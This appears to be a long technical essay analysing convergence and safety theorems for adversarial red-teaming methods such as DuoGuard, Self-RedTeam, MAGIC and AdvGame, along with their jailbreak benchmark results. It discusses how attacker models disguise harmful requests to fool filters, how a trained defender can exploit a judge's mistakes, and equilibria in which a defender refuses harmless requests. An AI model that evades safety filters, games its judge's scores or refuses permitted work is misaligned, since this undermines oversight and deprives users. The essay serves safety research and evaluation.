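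The published run used $\beta=0.01$. With 1,000 texts and $\gamma=0.01$, the factor $\gamma^{1+1/\beta}$ is then $0.01^{101}$, or $10^{-202}$, and $\kappa$ is about $4\times10^{207}$, while the proof requires it to be below 1. Even this figure understates $\kappa$, because it keeps $\alpha$ at 0.001. With so weak a penalty, the exact best response concentrates on the texts that the filter handles worst. Texts that it handles well almost disappear, and $\alpha$ shrinks with them. For example, if two texts are equally likely under the reference model and the filter assigns the correct label a probability of 50% on one and 49% on the other, the generator produces the second 7.5 times as often.

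The first version of the paper states that the generator and classifier "are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium" and gives the condition on $\beta$ only in the theorem that follows. The abstract of the conference version also claims to "rigorously demonstrate convergence" without mentioning $\beta$. Both statements are true of the idealised game when $\beta$ is large enough, but the theorem does not cover the published run.

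### How much of the requirement comes from the proof

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a value of $\kappa$ above 1 doesn't show that training diverges. Much of the enormous figure for $\kappa$ comes from loose steps in the proof.

One of these steps concerns the generator's reaction. Its best response is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that a change in the scores moves the probabilities by at most half as much, where many earlier papers had assumed a factor of 1. Putting this result into the DuoGuard proof replaces the constant with

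$$\kappa'=\frac{1}{\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma}.$$

The exponent $1/\beta$ no longer appears. In the thousand-text case, $\beta$ now has to exceed 100,000 instead of 400,000, and at $\beta=0.01$ the constant falls from $4\times10^{207}$ to $10^7$, if $\alpha$ really does stay at 0.001.

Another loose step in the proof replaces the reference model's probability for each text with 1. If the reference model is equally likely to write each of the 1,000 texts, keeping the true probability of 0.001 cuts the required $\beta$ to about 400. The generator can then shift the relative odds of two texts by only about 1%. Keeping the true probabilities would help less with real text, because the constant would depend on how much more likely the most predictable rewrite of a seed is than the rarest text overall.

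The conditions for convergence can be worked out exactly in the special case where all harmful seeds lead to the same distribution of rewrites and all harmless seeds lead to another, as in the two-text game. For any two texts, consider the difference between the filter's log-odds that each is harmful. In each round, this difference moves to the other side of its equilibrium value, and its distance from that value is multiplied by $1/\beta$. If the filter always plays its exact best response, with no floor at $\gamma$, training converges whenever $\beta$ is above 1, for any number of texts.

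| Argument, with 1,000 texts and $\gamma=0.01$ | $\beta$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| Published proof | about 400,000 |
| Published proof with Nair's constant | 100,000 |
| Published proof, keeping an even reference model's probabilities | about 400 |
| Exact calculation for the special case, without the floor $\gamma$ | 1 |

The growth of $\beta$ with the number of texts may well be an artefact of the proof. But $\beta=0.01$ is too small even for the most lenient row, where each round would multiply the distance from equilibrium by 100. This is a reason not to assume convergence at that value, but it doesn't settle what exact best responses would do on real text, because real seeds lead to different rewrites.

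Nair's own application shows that a strong penalty can lower the guaranteed catch rate. It concerns zero-sum games in which both players are penalized, with strength $\tau$, for departing from an even mixture of their options. Alternating responses converge if $\tau$ exceeds half the norm of the payoff table, a measure of its overall size. For the small game with two filters and two ways of writing, with catch rates as fractions, this means $\tau$ above about 0.63. Direct calculation shows that any value above 0.225 is enough, so this condition too is stricter than necessary. At $\tau=0.63$, the operator's equilibrium mixture guarantees a catch rate of only 56.8%, compared with 63.3% at the equilibrium without a penalty and 55% for an even split, which requires no training.

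*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves a related bound for games played over several steps. The weight of the penalty limits how far the penalised equilibrium can be from the original one. The penalised game is therefore a good approximation to the original when the weight is small, but a bound that grows to hundreds of thousands is too loose to be useful.

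### Labels that the filter must never be sure of

The condition on $\gamma$ requires the filter to leave some doubt about every text, which is reasonable for disputed texts. BeaverTails, one of the seed datasets, has labels from three annotators for each prompt-response pair. Deng and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if any of its labels was "unsafe", but kept a response only if all its labels were "unsafe". Other rules would have given some of these texts different labels.

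But the generator is supposed to preserve labels. If it always does, each text can come only from harmful seeds or only from harmless ones. The posterior probability that a text is harmful is then 0 or 1, and the filter's exact best response is to output that probability, which violates the condition.

Convergence is trivial in that case. With a floor of $\gamma=0.01$, the best filter assigns 99% probability to the correct label on every text. The generator then earns the same reward whatever it writes, so its best response is to copy the reference model, and the game reaches equilibrium after one move from each side, at any $\beta$. The filter makes no mistakes at this equilibrium, but only because the tabular setting lets it store a separate label for every possible text. A network with half a billion parameters has to generalise from examples, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it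 does so.

The theorem is nontrivial only when harmful and harmless seeds can lead to the same text, and in that case the objective rewards the generator for making labels wrong. If the generator turns a harmful seed into a harmless text, the text keeps the label "harmful", so a filter that correctly passes it incurs a high loss. In the two-text game, where each kind of seed can lead to either text, the filter misses 49.7% of harmful texts at the equilibrium for $\beta=0.01$, barely better than chance. That game exaggerates the overlap, but the instructions for DuoGuard's generator encourage some of it by asking for a "brand new" prompt that is "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation", whether the seed is harmful or harmless.

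The harmfulness check counteracts this, because the scores it accepts for harmless seeds don't overlap with those it accepts for harmful ones. If the judge always gave the same text the same score, no text could enter the data under both labels. The best filter for the generated texts would then reproduce the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

There are reasons to expect the judge to make mistakes. It is a copy of the generator, so both may make the same errors on slang and idioms. Its published instructions are also to decide whether a text is unsafe "within the French language and cultural context", although the rest of the template does not specify a language. This may be an error in the appendix, but if the same wording was used for German and Spanish texts, it would have made their scores less reliable.

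### The algorithm that was analysed and the one that ran

In the theorem, each player replaces its whole strategy with an exact best response to the other's latest strategy. The published algorithm differs from this procedure in ways that matter for convergence.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds should help, since responding to the whole history damps the swings that alternating best responses can produce. Adding only the texts that the filter got wrong is riskier when labels overlap. Suppose a text comes from harmful seeds 80% of the time, and the filter has learned from 100 copies to flag it. In the next round, the filter flags 100 new copies. The 80 from harmful seeds count as correct and are left out, while the 20 from harmless seeds count as mistakes and are added with the label "harmless". The training data then contain 80 harmful copies and 40 harmless ones, then 80 and 60 after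 the second round, and 80 and 80 after the third. At that point the filter has no basis for flagging a text that it was right to flag. The harmfulness check prevents this only as far as the judge is reliable.

The proof also assumes a fixed distribution of seeds, but the published algorithm draws them each round from the accumulated dataset, which includes texts generated earlier. The players therefore face a slightly different game each round. A generated text with the wrong label can then become a seed for more mislabeled texts.

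The practical game is also not exactly zero-sum. The filter minimises the sum of 12 losses, one per category of harm, while the generator learns only from whether its text fooled the filter.

When one text in a pair is always preferred to the other, $\beta$ also no longer sets how far the generator ends up from its reference model. The DPO loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so an exact minimiser would push the probability of the rejected text towards zero at any $\beta$. Early stopping limits the distance instead. The generator made a single pass over the pairs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, so it may have stayed close to its starting point despite the tiny penalty. Deng and colleagues also list an "RPO alpha" of 0.4. In widely used DPO software, a setting with that name adds a second term to the loss, absent from the theorem, which directly raises the probability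 of the preferred texts.

Finally, the published results cover only two rounds of generated data. In both the proof and the published algorithm, the two players update at the same time, so one player's change affects the other only in the next round. It therefore takes two rounds to shrink the distance to the equilibrium by the factor $\kappa$. Even if the theorem applied, two rounds would guarantee only a 50% reduction in this distance if $\kappa=0.5$, or a 10% reduction if $\kappa=0.9$. On hardware comparable to a cluster of H100 graphics processors, each round takes about 74 hours (48 to generate data, 16 to train the generator and 10 to train the filter), so ten rounds would take about a month.

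These departures don't make the procedure worse than the theorem's. Small steps and accumulated data probably make it more stable than exact best responses at $\beta=0.01$ would be, but the proof doesn't analyse the choices that would produce this stability.

### Average loss and worst-case error

An equilibrium would still be worth having, because it limits the damage that other attackers can do. Let $v$ be the value of the game and $p_\theta^*$ the filter at equilibrium. No generator $p_\phi$ can get a payoff above $v$ against this filter, so

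$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}[-\log p_\theta^*(y\mid\tilde{x})]\;\le\;v+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This limit applies to any attacker who starts from the same seeds, including a person, and it weakens as the attacker's texts move away from what the reference model would write. If an attacker turns each seed into one fixed text that the reference model would produce with a probability of about 2 in $10^{22}$, the divergence is 50. With $\beta=0.01$, this attacker can raise the average loss to at most $v+0.5$, which is a meaningful limit if $v$ is small. With $\beta=400{,}000$, the limit is $v$ plus 20 million, which has no effect because a filter with $\gamma=0.01$ can never have a loss above 4.6.

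The two guarantees therefore conflict, because the convergence proof requires a $\beta$ so large that the equilibrium reveals almost nothing about attackers. Reducing $\beta$ enough to make the equilibrium informative means the proof no longer shows that training reaches it.

Both sides of the inequality are averages, so even a low bound allows errors on individual texts. A filter gets a text wrong when it gives the correct label a probability below 50%, and its loss on that text is then more than 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 is therefore compatible with errors on about 10% of texts. Someone trying to get past the filter also has no reason to sample from a distribution. They can keep sending one text that works, and the filter will fail every time. A theorem would have to bound the loss on each permitted text separately to rule this out, which the objective of Mądry and colleagues is meant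 to do for small changes to images.

Distributionally robust optimisation makes the same distinction explicit. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how it replaces the average loss under one distribution with the highest average loss over a chosen set of distributions. If the set contains the distribution encountered in use, the training objective is an upper bound on the loss there. DuoGuard's penalty acts as a version of this set without a sharp boundary, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the guarantee weakens outside it.

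### The theorem as a guide to generating data

The best defence of the theorem is that a method can be useful without reaching an equilibrium. The minimax objective rewards texts that the filter gets wrong and that stay close to what a fluent language model would write. Both are sensible criteria for choosing training data. DuoGuard's benchmark gains, most of which came before the generator had any adversarial training, directly support the first.

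In a close precedent, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel and Hashimoto (2021) also trained a model against a neural generator and limited the generator's KL divergence. They chose a neural generator because earlier work had kept to simpler sets of distributions for which the minimax problem stayed exactly tractable. This made optimisation difficult in several ways, so they relaxed the generator's objective and developed rules of thumb for choosing settings. The resulting models were more robust than comparable ones on toy problems and realistic language tasks. In toxicity detection, they were more robust to changes in the mix of demographic groups, although the training used no information about the groups.

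Michel and Hashimoto also used the adversaries after training to decide which of two models was more robust. DuoGuard's developers could similarly keep the generator from every round and test each new filter against all of them. A filter that beats the latest generator but loses to an earlier one would reveal cycling, which the convergence theorem rules out only when $\beta$ is large.

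## What has been proved when the language model itself is the defender?

Unlike a filter, a language model that answers prompts can easily fall back on refusing. This makes it possible to prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium, which the DuoGuard theorem doesn't show. Four methods have theorems about contests between such a defender and an attacker model that writes the prompts.

### Why a defender is safe at equilibrium

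Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam, after red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the game they analyse, the attacker draws a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\mu$, and the defender sees the prompt and draws a response $y$ from a distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$. A judge then gives the pair a reward $r(x,y)$. Harmful responses score −1, refusals score 0, and other safe responses score between 0 and 1. The defender wants a high reward and the attacker a low one:

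$$\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The theorem states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives a harmful response to some prompt $x_0$.
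2. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would bring the payoff down to −1.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing strategy, so the equilibrium payoff must already be −1.
4. If the defender switched to refusing every prompt, the payoff would rise to at least 0, whatever the attacker sent.
5. The defender would then have gained by changing strategy alone, which is impossible at an equilibrium. So there is no such prompt.

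The first three steps show only that a harmful response to a single prompt lowers the defender's payoff as much as harmful responses to every prompt. The contradiction comes from the refusal in step 4. The defender doesn't have to find $x_0$ or know anything about the attacker, because refusing works against every prompt.

In fact, the theorem adds little to this assumption. Since the defender moves after seeing the prompt, the value of the game is

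$$V=\min_x\max_y r(x,y),$$

which is at least 0 exactly when every prompt has some response that scores at least 0. If every response to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would send that prompt. The important assumption is therefore that a refusal is always available and always scores higher than a harmful response. That is reasonable for a language model, provided that the judge scores correctly.

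Liu and colleagues state the result only for exact equilibria, but the same argument covers approximate ones. The Nash gap is the total that the two players could gain if each changed strategy while the other's strategy stayed fixed. If the gap is $\varepsilon$, the defender's average reward on every prompt is at least $-\varepsilon$. If no safe response to a request scores above 0, the chance of a harmful response is then at most $\varepsilon$.

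A defender that is safe in this sense may not be useful. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusing is the best response, and the defender refuses everything. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues take half of their 26,000 training prompts from harmless requests, some of which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. They also penalise the defender for refusing harmless prompts, which changes the game in a way that affects the proof.

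### From average safety to every response

Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. *MAGIC* points out that the argument above then bounds only the average reward on each prompt, and in that average good responses can offset harmful ones.

For example, suppose the best response to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0, and the best response to prompt B is a helpful answer, which scores 1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender always refuses it. If the defender received B, it would give the helpful answer half the time and a harmful one, which scores −1, the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to B, because the average score there is also 0. The defender gains nothing by improving its response to B, because B is never sent. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's responses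 to B would be harmful.

*MAGIC* excludes such cases by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. The theorem assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other fallback that scores at least 0, so every response the defender might give also scores at least 0.

The proof takes one prompt at a time. Let $M$ be the highest score that any response to the prompt can get. The defender could always give a response that scores $M$, so its best-response strategy must average at least $M$. Since no response scores more than $M$, ever giving a lower-scoring one would bring the average below $M$. Every response the defender gives must therefore score exactly $M$, which is at least as high as the fallback's score.

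This proof does not depend on the attacker's reward, so it holds for any attacker objective. It also rules out a defender that refuses everything, as long as the judge scores a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. However, it requires a stronger kind of equilibrium, subgame perfection, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, even though training gives it feedback only on the prompts it receives.

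### A unique equilibrium with separate rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents a method named AdvGame, in which the attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the defender's. Each training example has a seed request $s$ and a label $c$, harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the seed as a prompt $x$, and the defender responds with $y$. The attacker and the defender then maximise, respectively,

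$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with the penalties averaged over seeds and prompts.

The proof that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium works backwards from the defender's move. Once the prompt has arrived, the attacker's strategy has no further effect on which response is best. In the tabular setting the penalty makes the defender's objective strictly concave, so each prompt has a single best distribution of responses:

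$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta}.$$

Once the defender's strategy is determined, the attacker has an ordinary maximisation problem, which is also strictly concave and has one solution. The proof requires neither the minimax theorem nor a fixed-point argument.

The attacker's penalty also means that the attacker's solution gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model could write, except rewrites that the rules forbid. The defender therefore can't neglect any of these prompts, so the two-prompt example above can't arise among them.

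However, the formula for $\pi^*$ lets the defender see the seed and its label, and a real defender sees only the prompt. AdvGame's developers acknowledge in their appendix that the trained model has to infer the rest. If different seeds can lead to the same prompt, the defender's best response becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\mid x\big]\Big),$$

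where the average runs over the seeds that could have produced $x$. How likely each seed is depends on how the attacker rewrites, so the defender's best response depends on the attacker again, as the filter's did in the DuoGuard game. An equilibrium still exists, by the same standard theorem that Brückner and colleagues used for spam filters, but the proof of uniqueness no longer applies.

The gap may be small in practice. A rewrite never wins in AdvGame if it changes the meaning of its seed, so the overlap should mostly involve ambiguous requests. For example, a question about picking a lock could be a faithful rewrite of a request from a burglar or from a tenant who has lost a key.

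### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Only one of the four methods comes with a convergence theorem. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, study a zero-sum game with payoff

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)-R_{\text{div}}(x)\,\big].$$

In their safety experiments, $r$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the response being safe. $R_{\text{div}}$ is a bonus that the attacker earns for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In every round, each player responds to the opponent's last strategy and pays a penalty for departing from its own last strategy, instead of from a fixed reference model. The defender's update is then

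$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the multiplicative-weights method described earlier, applied separately to each prompt. The attacker uses the same method to choose prompts. The theorem follows from the no-regret argument. After $T$ rounds, the players' average strategies have a Nash gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The appendix shows how far the analysed algorithm is from the one that ran. The theorem covers the average of the strategies from all rounds, but the practical algorithm returns the last ones. The analysis starts both players from a uniform choice among all possible texts, while the experiments started from fine-tuned language models. It also assumes that each player solves its problem exactly in every round and can set the probability of each text separately. (The attacker's update has a sign error in the 2024 appendix, which the standard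 argument corrects.)

The constants matter as well. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible prompts and rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, the bound on the attacker's average regret is

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\mathcal{X}|}{T}},$$

and the defender's bound has the same form, with the number of possible responses in place of $|\mathcal{X}|$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of 512 tokens, the logarithm is about 5,300. Guaranteeing a Nash gap of 0.1 with $R_{\max}=1$ would then take about 4.2 million rounds. In the experiments, the defender trained for 200 steps and the attacker for 400 before the other took over. The published training curves cover 800 steps, or two turns for the defender and one for the attacker.

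Zheng and colleagues note that without the diversity bonus, the attacker would converge on the single prompt on which the defender does worst. They analyse a simplified bonus, with weight $\gamma$, and assume that every prompt the attacker might send has a probability of at least $U$. The bound then replaces $R_{\max}$ with $R_{\max}+\gamma\ln(1/U)$. But exact updates from a uniform start leave every possible prompt with some probability, so $U$ can't exceed $1/|\mathcal{X}|$. In the example above, a weight of 0.01 would multiply the number of rounds needed for a given bound on the attacker's regret by nearly 3,000.

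The 2024 abstract reports convergence without stating any conditions. The abstract of the conference version, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), adds that convergence holds "under mild assumptions". However, the result assumes exact optimisation over every possible text, which is not a mild assumption for a language model.

The other methods have weaker guarantees. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that their theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". *MAGIC* describes computing an exact equilibrium as generally intractable for large language models, and approximates one by training each player in turn while the other stays fixed.

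Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training approaches the safe region, because by the end their defender gave harmless responses to nearly all of the attacker's prompts. This shows that the defender beats its current opponent, but it would be more informative to train a new attacker against the frozen defender, the test suggested for DuoGuard.

Another difficulty with Self-RedTeam is that the attacker and defender share one set of weights. Updating one therefore changes the other, whereas the idea of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change strategy alone. AdvGame argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Both AdvGame and *MAGIC* use separate models. Sharing weights takes fewer computing resources, and Liu and colleagues reduce the conflict between the roles by normalising each role's training signal separately.

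### Whether the players' interests are opposed

The theoretical advantages of zero-sum games described earlier include a guaranteed value for the defender at equilibrium and convergence on average under no-regret training. Step 3 of Liu and colleagues' proof relies on the attacker and defender having opposed interests, because it assumes that the attacker would want to send any prompt that draws a harmful response.

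AdvGame's developers argue that the game is not naturally zero-sum. The defender should answer benign requests helpfully and "deflect" harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The developers expect this to make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender unprepared for real attacks. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other.

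This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. Self-RedTeam's judge, a classifier called WildGuard, checks whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Gibberish in response to a harmless prompt is neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender gets the full reward and the attacker gains nothing. On a harmful prompt, gibberish earns the defender the reward for harmlessness but not the reward for refusing. However, this scheme does not reward the defender for writing well. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's reward alone could lower the quality of ordinary conversation, and they added conventional training on good answers to prevent this.

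The supposedly zero-sum games are not exactly zero-sum in practice. Self-RedTeam rewards both players for following a set format and rewards the attacker for preserving the seed's intent. *MAGIC* also rewards its attacker for following a format. Liu and colleagues interpret such terms as limits on what each player may do, which would leave the payoff zero-sum. Training enforces these limits only through finite rewards and penalties, so it solves an approximation of the zero-sum game.

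The experiments don't settle the dispute, because the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam gives the attacker different goals and uses separate models. But *MAGIC*'s theorem shows that safety at equilibrium doesn't require a zero-sum game. The quality of the attacks produced during training is the better reason to prefer one set of attacker rewards over another.

### What the attacker contributes

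In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of Self-RedTeam's developers, argues for training the attacker and defender together. Current safety methods can't guarantee harmless responses. Developers usually attack a fixed model, collect the successful prompts and train on them later, which in Jaques's view keeps finding the same few exploits. If both players train at once, the defender learns to resist each attack soon after the attacker finds it, so the attacker has to look for new ones and should eventually cover the whole space of attacks. The game also has a safe equilibrium, which Jaques describes as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model".

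The theorems don't support the practical part of this argument, though it is plausible. In the tabular setting, the best response to a prompt is whichever scores highest, however often the attacker sends that prompt. AdvGame's uniqueness proof relies on this. Zheng and colleagues' update for the defender contains no term for the attacker. After $T$ rounds, if a response scores $\Delta$ less than the best one, its odds relative to the best one have fallen by a factor of $e^{T\Delta/\beta}$, whichever prompts the attacker preferred. The defender improves in every round, so its last strategy is at least as good as the average that the theorem analyses.

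An attacker that never learned, but sent each possible prompt occasionally, would therefore lead to the same ideal defender. So Liu and colleagues' claim that fixing either player nullifies the safety guarantee isn't true of the attacker in their theorem's game. Alternating training cycled with filters, but it can't in this game because the defender's best response never changes.

A learning attacker matters because real models generalise imperfectly. No training run can include every prompt, and each update to the defender's weights changes its responses to many prompts. An attacker that finds the defender's current mistakes directs limited training to where it should help most. It may also find a wider range of mistakes if the defender keeps changing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both players learned,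 no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. In AdvGame, an attacker that learned only the output format left the defender almost as safe on one benchmark but clearly less safe on two others.

These are empirical reasons for training the players together. The tabular setting leaves out generalisation, so the theorems can't show how much it helps to have an attacker that learns or whether the defender's good behaviour extends to prompts that neither player has tried.

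### Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones

Developers don't want a defender that refuses everything. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the defender to strategies that "must not refuse benign queries" and state that the theorem applies unchanged. But step 4 of the proof has the defender switch to refusing every prompt, which this restriction forbids.

Repairing the proof requires the defender to switch to a strategy that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely. Such a strategy exists in the tabular setting, where each prompt can have its own entry in the table. To follow it, a real network must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, however the attacker disguises them. That ability is much of what the training is supposed to produce, so the repaired proof assumes a large part of its conclusion.

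The same appendix also includes the reward for appropriate refusals in the payoff. Under that interpretation, a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0 if the reward for harmlessness is at least as large as the penalty for a needless refusal. A positive average score then no longer implies safety.

Suppose a network can't distinguish a certain harmful request from a certain harmless one, so it has to refuse both with the same probability. If the rewards and penalties for harmlessness and for appropriate refusal are all 1 in size, Self-RedTeam's scoring gives the defender these totals:

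| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 0 |
| Answer | −2 | 2 |

At equilibrium, the defender refuses two thirds of the time and the attacker sends the harmful request one third of the time. The defender averages 2/3 on both requests, which is above 0, but it still answers a third of the harmful requests and refuses two thirds of the harmless ones. More training against the same attacker would help only if it taught the network to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

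Even a perfect network could face this problem in *MAGIC*, where the refusal reward depends on whether the original seed was harmful, not on the prompt the defender receives. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, the defender loses reward for answering it. DuoGuard had the same mismatch between texts and inherited labels.

### What remains possible under a penalty

The safety theorems of Liu and colleagues and *MAGIC* leave out the penalty for departing from the reference model, although both methods use one in training. With a penalty, the defender's best response never rules out anything that the reference model might write. From AdvGame's formula, the odds of a harmful response relative to a safe one at equilibrium are

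$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{safe}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{safe}\mid x)}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. AdvGame uses $\beta=0.1$. If the safe response scores 1 more than the harmful one, the penalised game therefore cuts the odds of harm by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

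Whether that is enough depends on the reference model. The table covers the simple case where that model either gives a particular harmful response or refuses.

| Reference model refuses | Chance of harm at equilibrium, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.005% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 97.8% |

The last row is a prompt on which the reference model almost never refuses, which is the kind attackers look for when they write jailbreaks. The model can still refuse, but the refusal argument fails because the penalty for always refusing exceeds the gain of 1 from avoiding harm. That penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of one over the reference model's chance of refusing, or about 1.4 here.

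The size of $\Delta$ depends on how consistently the judge prefers the safe response. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two responses, and the theory converts its preferences into rewards. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to picking the safe response 73% of the time. If the judge picks it 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6 and the odds of harm fall by a factor of about $10^{20}$. If the judge picks it 52.5% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of only 2.7.

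A smaller $\beta$ makes harmful responses much rarer. Self-RedTeam uses $\beta = 0.01$, which would reduce the odds of harm by a factor of about $10^{43}$ for the same reward difference of 1. But a weaker penalty also makes the defender follow the judge more closely, including where the judge is wrong.

### Safe according to the judge

These theorems define safety by a judge's scores, and the judge is often itself a filter. Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard, *MAGIC* uses Qwen3Guard, and Zheng and colleagues mainly use Llama Guard. *MAGIC* is stricter because it counts responses labeled "controversial" as harmful, but its definition of safety still depends on the judge's labels.

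An equilibrium can turn a judge's rare mistake into the defender's regular behaviour. According to *MAGIC*'s proof, a defender at equilibrium gives only responses that get the highest possible score. If the judge scores one harmful response to a prompt above every other response, the defender gives that response every time, even if the judge is right about all the others.

A penalty limits this effect. Suppose the judge wrongly scores a harmful response 1 point higher than a refusal, and the reference model is a million times more likely to refuse than to give that response. With $\beta=0.1$, the defender at equilibrium gives the harmful response about 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, it does so almost always. No single value of $\beta$ is best for every prompt, because a strong penalty protects against the judge's mistakes when the reference model would normally refuse, but a weak one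 protects against jailbreaks that the reference model would normally obey.

Real training stops well short of an exact best response, so a defender may never find the judge's worst mistakes. Liu and colleagues also report safety gains on judges and labels not used in training, which is evidence that their model learned more than how to get good scores from WildGuard. That evidence comes from tests, not from the theorem, which would hold even if the judge were often wrong.

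## How safe are the models trained this way when they are tested?

If training reached the equilibria in these theorems, the judge would never rate any response harmful, whatever the prompt. The models trained with Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame fall well short of that. Training made them much safer against single-turn attacks, which use one prompt, but in most tests only a little safer against multi-turn attacks, which span a conversation.

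### The three experiments

All three groups started from small open models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to much larger or newer models. All three also took their seed requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The attackers rewrote the dataset's plain requests during training. One test used its separate set of jailbreak prompts, so that test is closer to the training data than the others.

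Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with WildGuard as the judge. The attacker rewrote half of the seeds, and the defender received the other half unchanged. Each run took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

*MAGIC* covers three models and uses Qwen3Guard as the training judge. The attacker first learned from worked examples of rewriting, then the defender and attacker took turns training for 15 steps each. The training formula includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, but its strength is zero in the published settings.

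*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* covers two models, each trained for up to 48 hours on 16 processors. The judge, which compares responses in pairs, was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for one and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the other.

The judges used in testing also matter. Liu and colleagues tested mainly with WildGuard, the same judge they used in training. *MAGIC* also relies mainly on its training judge, Qwen3Guard, to test its Qwen models, but uses WildGuard for Llama. AdvGame's main tests use GPT-4o, which was not used in its training.

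### Fixed attack prompts

In the simplest test, every model receives the same list of single-turn jailbreak prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response) for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. The results in each column come from the paper that introduced that method.

| Test | Self-RedTeam | *MAGIC* | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 31.6% → 4.7% |
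| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 69.6% → 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 2.3% | 38.6% → 1.2% |

Every rate fell, often by a large factor. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar except on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. AdvGame cut the model's rate on HarmBench from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

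These figures also show that training stopped short of an equilibrium. The judge in this table also gave the training rewards for Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, so their final rates would all be zero at the equilibria in their theorems. Instead, *MAGIC*'s defender gave harmful responses to about 400 of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues tested with random sampling turned off, so each failure is a prompt that draws a harmful response every time. Under the scoring in their theorem, one such prompt makes the Nash gap at least 1.

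### Harmless requests and general ability

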